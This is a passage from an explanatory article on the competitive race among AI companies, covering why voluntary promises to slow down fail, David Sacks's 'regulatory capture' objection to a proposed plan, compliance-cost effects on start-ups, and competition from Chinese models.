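The table shows the company's own gain. Each company gains more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get $1 billion each. If both waited, they would get $1.5 billion each. A law that makes both wait solves the problem, but a promise to wait doesn't, because each company gains by breaking it.

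David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. His objection assumes that leading companies support regulation because it hurts their competitors more. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would take less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of early 2026, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with $200 million in sales. A slower race might also ease the price cuts that kept business spending flat in the autumn.

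Both assumptions can be true. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos, which supports the claim that a company that waits alone falls behind. It also means Anthropic would gain from a rule that made its rivals wait too. The details of a law would determine how far it protected the leaders. Exempting small developers would remove most of the burden on start-ups, and a wait that begins only when a company builds a much stronger model would mainly affect the leading companies.

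An American law would constrain foreign developers less than American ones. Chinese models handle about 40% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Walker's figures. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, American companies would still face some of the pressure to rush that the law was meant to remove.
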